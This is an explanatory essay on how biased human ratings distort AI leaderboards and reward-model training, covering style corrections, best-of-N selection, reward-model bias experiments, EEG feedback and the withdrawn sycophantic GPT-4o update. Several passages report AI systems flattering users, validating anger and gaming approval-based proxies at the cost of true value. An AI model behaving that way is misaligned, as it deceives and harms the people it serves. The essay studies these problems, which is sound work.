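Here is an invented example. Voters would prefer answer A to answer B by 0.3 if the two were equally long, on the *logistic scale*, which turns a difference *d* into a share of the votes:

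share of votes for A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))

If A scores 0.3 higher than B, A gets 57% of the votes. But if B is longer and the extra length adds 0.5 to B's score, the difference becomes 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and A gets only 45%. If an analyst estimates the 0.5 correctly and removes it, A's estimated share returns to 57%.

Whether this is an improvement depends on why length added 0.5:

- **Voters liked A more but took length as a sign of effort.** Length distorted their reports, and 57% is the better measure of what they liked.
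- **Voters liked the extra detail.** They preferred B as it stood, so 45% was accurate and the correction has removed a real preference.
- **Both happened.** Say 0.2 of the effect was distortion and 0.3 was liking. Voters then liked the two answers equally, and the accurate figure is 50%, which neither method gives.

Every case produces the same votes, so an analyst could collect a million more and estimate the 0.5 very precisely without learning which case applies. Labels that attribute a text to a person or an AI create a similar problem, because the analyst can't tell from a shift in votes whether readers' enjoyment changed.

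PRISM offers some reason to think that liking plays a part. People who asked for shorter answers rewarded length less than others did, which we wouldn't expect if everyone used length as a shortcut regardless of taste. PRISM also told the models to stay under 50 words, so extra length often meant extra substance, and far more people asked for longer answers than for shorter ones. But because of that word limit, the 5.6 points may not apply to systems that write a page when a paragraph would do.

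To separate the explanations better, researchers could pad an answer without adding information and let people choose between the padded and original versions. They could then tell people that both versions contain the same information and let them choose again. Those who had taken length as a sign of substance should switch to the shorter version, while those who enjoy a leisurely style should not. Someone would still have to check separately whether the answer was correct.

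### How leaderboards adjust for style

Public leaderboards mostly rely on statistical corrections. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started Arena under the name Chatbot Arena, announced the site's correction in August 2024. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, explains the method. The usual ranking gives each model a score, and the difference between two models' scores predicts the vote through the logistic formula above. The corrected version adds terms for length and for the number of headings, bold phrases and lists, and so estimates how each model would do if style were equal.

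For each of these features, the method divides the difference between the two answers by their total. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. Length mattered far more than formatting. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Li and colleagues warn that longer answers may also be better, for instance because they show the steps of an argument, and they hope to run randomised trials.

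Others have since extended the list of corrections. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

The right correction can also vary with the task. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena switched its ranking of AI search tools to the plain method in August 2025, because style affected those votes differently and it wanted to study how. In May 2026 it added two corrections for votes that it collects by interrupting ordinary chats with a comparison. Those voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to.

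Correcting for position is much safer than correcting for length. Hardly anyone likes an answer more because it is on the left, so removing that advantage removes little except error. It is less clear whether to correct for the advantage of a familiar company, since a voter may reasonably prefer an answer that continues in the style of the conversation. Loading time affects the experience of using the system, though not the quality of the answer.

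Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, partly by what happens during a session, such as whether users download files or express disapproval. These signals need to be interpreted as carefully as votes. One originally credited a model for fixing a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model had more chances to earn credit if it made more mistakes, and no chance if it made none. Arena changed the formula in September.

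## Ranking and training AI systems on ratings

If voters overrate long answers, a leaderboard based on their votes misleads readers about which model is best without changing the models. Training a model on the same votes makes it write longer answers.

### From a vote to a trained system

The woman's vote for the longer answer about her picture frame is a paired judgment, the raw material of most reward models. A reward model is usually a language model that a developer has modified to produce a single number, its score for an answer to a particular question. As Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues explain in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), the difference between two answers' scores predicts the vote. The formula is the logistic one that leaderboards apply to whole models. Training takes these steps:

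1. The reward model scores the two answers about the frame. Say the short, correct one gets 0.4 and the long one gets 0.2. The formula then gives a 45% chance that the woman votes for the long one.
2. She did vote for the long one, so the training software adjusts the reward model slightly, raising the long answer's score and lowering the short one's.
3. The software repeats this with many thousands of votes.
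4. The AI system writes new answers and the reward model scores them. The software then adjusts the system so that it becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones.
5. The adjusted system writes more answers, and the scoring and adjusting start again.

In the last two steps, the reward model's scores replace people's votes, which were already a stand-in for their reactions. As the system changes, it also writes answers unlike any that people voted on, and the reward model's scores for those answers are extrapolations.

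Training a reward model reduces random voting errors but keeps biases that many voters share. If a few voters click the wrong button, their mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of pairs. But if many voters favour numbered lists because they look thorough, the reward model will give lists higher scores, since this helps it predict votes.

### Picking the best of 100 answers

A developer can also use a reward model without further training. In *best-of-N selection*, the system writes many answers to a question, and the user sees only the one the reward model scores highest. This method is simple enough to show with numbers how a good proxy can fail.

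Suppose a system writes 100 answers whose true value to the user follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each answer's rating is its true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5. The ratings then describe the 100 answers well, because they have a correlation of 0.82 with true value and their average is close to the average true value.

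The developer then picks the top-rated of the 100 answers. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.508. The ratings have a variance of 1.5, or a standard deviation of 1.225, so the top rating averages about 3.07. True value accounts for only two thirds of the variance in ratings (1 ÷ 1.5), so the top-rated answer's true value averages two thirds of 3.07, or about 2.05, compared with about 2.51 for the best answer available.

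The developer has still gained a lot, since a randomly chosen answer would be worth 0 on average. But the winner's rating overstates its value by about 1, because an answer is more likely to be rated highest if its error is positive. A company that tests many versions of a model and announces the best one's score overstates its quality in the same way, though the random part of the error is small when there are many votes.

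#### When raters share the error

If the errors are random, the developer can average ten people's ratings of each answer. This lowers the error variance to 0.05 and raises the winner's expected value from 2.05 to about 2.45. If the error comes from a cue that sways all ten people equally, averaging doesn't reduce it, and the winner's expected value stays at 2.05.

Training makes a shared error worse because the system can produce more of the cue that causes it. Suppose each flattering sentence adds 0.3 to an answer's rating because people enjoy it, but displaces advice that would have added 0.2 to both the rating and the true value. Each flattering sentence then raises the rating by 0.1 and lowers the true value by 0.2. Ten such sentences raise the rating by 1 and lower the true value by 2, while a developer who watches only the ratings sees steady improvement.

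#### When a few errors are very large

The example also assumed that large errors are rare, as they are in a normal distribution. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, extreme values are more common. Suppose a glitch adds 7 points to the rating of one answer in 100, regardless of the answer's true value, and all other ratings are perfect. The error variance is again about 0.5, and the correlation with true value 0.82. The table shows the expected true value of the chosen answer.

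| Answers to choose from | Best available | Top-rated, normal errors | Top-rated, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.26 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.05 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.65 | 1.50 |

With 100 answers, there is a 63% chance that the glitch affects at least one, and an affected answer is almost always chosen. The developer would do better to choose from 10. The correlation is the same whether there are 10 answers or 100, so the developer can't use it to detect the problem.

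Real reward models are also less accurate at picking the right answer from several than at comparing two. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on sets of four answers in different styles, with each request worded so that only one answer suited it. The best accuracy was 69.97% on pairs, where guessing would give 50%, and 49.27% on all four, where guessing would give 25%. Some drop is unavoidable, since the right answer has to beat three others instead of one. Language models wrote the requests and people checked only a fifth of the sets, so these figures measure how well reward models match answers to instructions, and people may not like the same answers best.

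### Adding one feature at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues altered answers to find out which cues reward models rely on. They used 100 questions each to study length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and *sycophancy* (excessive agreement or flattery). Every sycophancy question contained an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques.

GPT-4o rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For vagueness, the researchers were the judges because the questions were technical. Four reward models then scored the same pairs, and three general language models judged them.

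On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with about half for random guessing. They scored the longer answer higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. On both jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. They agreed with people much more often on lists, which they scored higher 89.5% of the time, about as often as people chose them.

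The length result comes close to the padding test described earlier. When extra length mostly added no substance, people leaned towards the shorter answer, unlike the participants in PRISM.

The reward models may favor jargon because of their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Those answers may often have been better for other reasons, such as expertise. The altered pairs isolate the effect of jargon, as moving the bestseller cards isolated the effect of the cards in the museum shop.

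#### How good the human standard was

The human votes were also noisy. The published agreement figures imply that, among pairs with a clear majority, all three people agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. Some of the reward models' apparent mistakes on these features are therefore probably due to noise in the human votes. The overall preference for shorter answers is less likely to be noise, because coin tosses would rarely favour the shorter answer in two thirds of nearly 90 pairs.

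People chose the more sycophantic answer about half the time, the reward models slightly less often, and the language models acting as judges about 75–85% of the time. A developer who replaces human raters with AI judges could therefore end up with a more flattering system.

### Flattery that people enjoy

Suppose the woman tells an AI system that she shouted at her sister over where to hang the poster, and the system replies that anyone would have done the same. She feels better and clicks the thumbs-up. Her rating may accurately reflect her pleasure, and she would give it again next week. The reply may still be bad for her if it leads her not to apologize when she should.

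This is the second of the two gaps described earlier, the one that better reporting doesn't close.

#### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

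OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which reflect things like whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It gave more weight to the users' reaction than to the testers' concerns and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

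This is the company's early assessment, and it includes no figures. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and fresher data, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the clicks contributed. But the episode shows that a model can pass a test based on users' approval because of the behaviour that makes it worse. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

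#### An experiment on flattering advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured both the approval and the harm. In one of their three experiments, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI system over eight turns. Half talked to a system that endorsed what they had done about as often as commercial systems do, and the rest talked to one that did not endorse it.

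People who had talked to the endorsing system rated its replies about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined being the person in a conflict whom an online community had judged to be wrong. They again rated flattering replies higher in quality, by up to 15%, and their willingness to make amends fell by 21% and 28% in the two experiments.

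These experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so some of the difference could come from criticism making people more apologetic and less pleased with the system. In the live conversations, some participants may also have been right not to apologise. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm because they came with an outside verdict, but nobody had a real relationship at stake in them.

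The quality ratings may also have been inaccurate reports. Participants often called the flattering system "objective", "fair" or "honest". They may have mistaken their enjoyment of its agreement for a sign of good judgment, in which case their quality ratings reflected their pleasure.

People can recognise flattery when a researcher asks about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), the average sycophancy ratings for highly sycophantic and less sycophantic chatbots were 2.32 standard deviations apart. If the ratings follow bell curves, a random rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would be higher than a random rating of a less sycophantic one about 95% of the time. A developer could therefore detect some flattery by asking "Did it just agree with you?" as well as "Was it good?", although subtler flattery would be harder to spot.

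#### How much flattery people want

If people always preferred more flattery, training on ratings would push systems towards it without limit. Two other experiments suggest that they don't.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested one language model under different instructions. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two versions were told to flatter users, one mildly and one strongly, and a baseline version had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept insisting on wrong answers, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly flattering version 8.7%.

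About 400 people then used these versions, half to discuss policy questions and half to get feedback on emails they were writing. They found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they didn't rate either flattering version significantly higher than the baseline, and which version they used made no detectable difference to the quality of the finished emails. The accuracy figures come from a separate benchmark, so the participants weren't necessarily rating the objective version lower for correcting them.

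*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that people rated a more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. The 1,500 participants made decisions about matters such as investments and donations, mostly with real rewards. Some got advice from the ordinary chatbot, some from the more sycophantic one, and some had no chatbot.

The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported what the person was inclined to do. Yet its advice moved people away from their initial inclinations on average and made them more accurate on tasks with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in its replies outweighed the sycophancy. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted that the advice would push people further in the direction they were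 leaning.

The three studies are consistent if people dislike losing the ordinary level of agreement but have little desire for more. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval, while the others could compare ordinary agreement with extra agreement. The tasks also differed, and someone who wants to hear that she was right about her sister may be happier with flattery than someone choosing an investment. Even if people want only so much flattery, a reward model could fail to learn the limit if few of its training votes involved extreme flattery.

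### Brain signals as feedback

Some researchers have tried to get feedback from the brain instead of asking for a rating. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from ten people, who each saw 130 AI-generated images with the requests that had produced them. Participants viewed each image for three seconds, marked it "satisfied" or "unsatisfied", and then judged it again. The researchers discarded trials in which the two answers differed.

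The researchers trained a model to predict the remaining answers from brain activity recorded shortly before the button press. It was right 80.68% of the time, with the two answers equally common. They then connected it to an image generator. When the model predicted from the EEG that a person was dissatisfied, a language model rewrote the request and the generator made a new image. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of images that satisfied people rose from 65% on the first attempt to 92% by the end.

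Much of that gain could come from the extra attempts. If each unsatisfying image had got just one retry with the same 65% chance of success, the total would have reached about 88%. To find out what the EEG contributed, the researchers would need to compare it with random retries and with retries triggered by a button.

Having people rate images with a button would probably work better than using their EEG. The EEG model learned to reproduce the participants' own ratings and got about one in five wrong, so it can't detect a reaction that the ratings missed. Discarding inconsistent answers also removed the cases where a second source of information would have helped most. Many of the images had obvious errors, such as the wrong number of ice cubes, so the EEG may reflect noticing a mistake more than displeasure. The method was mainly meant for people who can't speak or press a button, and it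 could be valuable to them, but all ten participants were healthy.

Robotics researchers have used the brain response that occurs when a person notices an error as a reward signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) describes this response as attractive because it is involuntary and doesn't interrupt the task. It also notes that earlier systems often reduced the response to a yes-or-no signal, and that many needed calibrating for each user. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), signals based on EEG sped up training for nearly all 12 participants, even when the signals were only moderately accurate. But the experiment compared this with training on infrequent rewards alone, so it doesn't show that brain signals are better than ratings.

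### Why developers still use ratings

Ratings carry a lot of information despite their errors. In the best-of-100 example, choosing the highest-rated answer gave one worth 2.05, compared with 0 for a random choice. In the PRISM follow-up, people chose the model trained on everyone's ratings more often than the ordinary version. OpenAI still considers user feedback critical, and says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

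The alternatives to human ratings are also proxies, and some are worse. The AI judges favoured agreeable answers far more than people did. In the GPT-4o episode, the automated tests did not detect the problem, and the best warning came from expert testers who described how the model felt to use.

Developers can try to correct a reward model's known biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the answer that people had rejected. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs, so that the feature appeared only in losing answers. This cut average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. The effect varied a good deal by feature:

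| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from no change. The method trains a reward model to always penalize a feature, which helps when people dislike the feature but not when they often like it, as they do with lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't use the corrected reward models to train an AI system, so it is unknown whether doing so would produce better answers. It is also unknown whether dropping inconsistent raters, as Ghafouri and colleagues proposed, would produce better answers.

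Matching people's votes more closely isn't enough to address sycophancy, because people may vote for a harmful answer. Developers need a test that doesn't depend on approval. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* describes one that works for factual questions. Researchers ask a model the same question with and without a remark such as "I think the answer is X", where X is wrong, and count how often the remark turns a correct answer into a wrong one. No such test exists for the woman's quarrel with her sister, because nobody has a correct answer to check the model's against.

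After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let testers' impressions block a launch even when metrics looked good. It also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI reported no measured results for any of these changes in its two statements.

Waiting before asking for a rating would help in some cases. A month later, the woman would know whether the frame had stayed on the wall and whether she and her sister were speaking. But fewer people respond after a month, and by then she may have had dozens of other conversations with the system, so the developer would struggle to tell which reply was responsible for the outcome. She might also never find out that the advice was bad. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a harm that builds up over time, and someone who finds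 her friends more tiring than they used to be may well blame them rather than the system.
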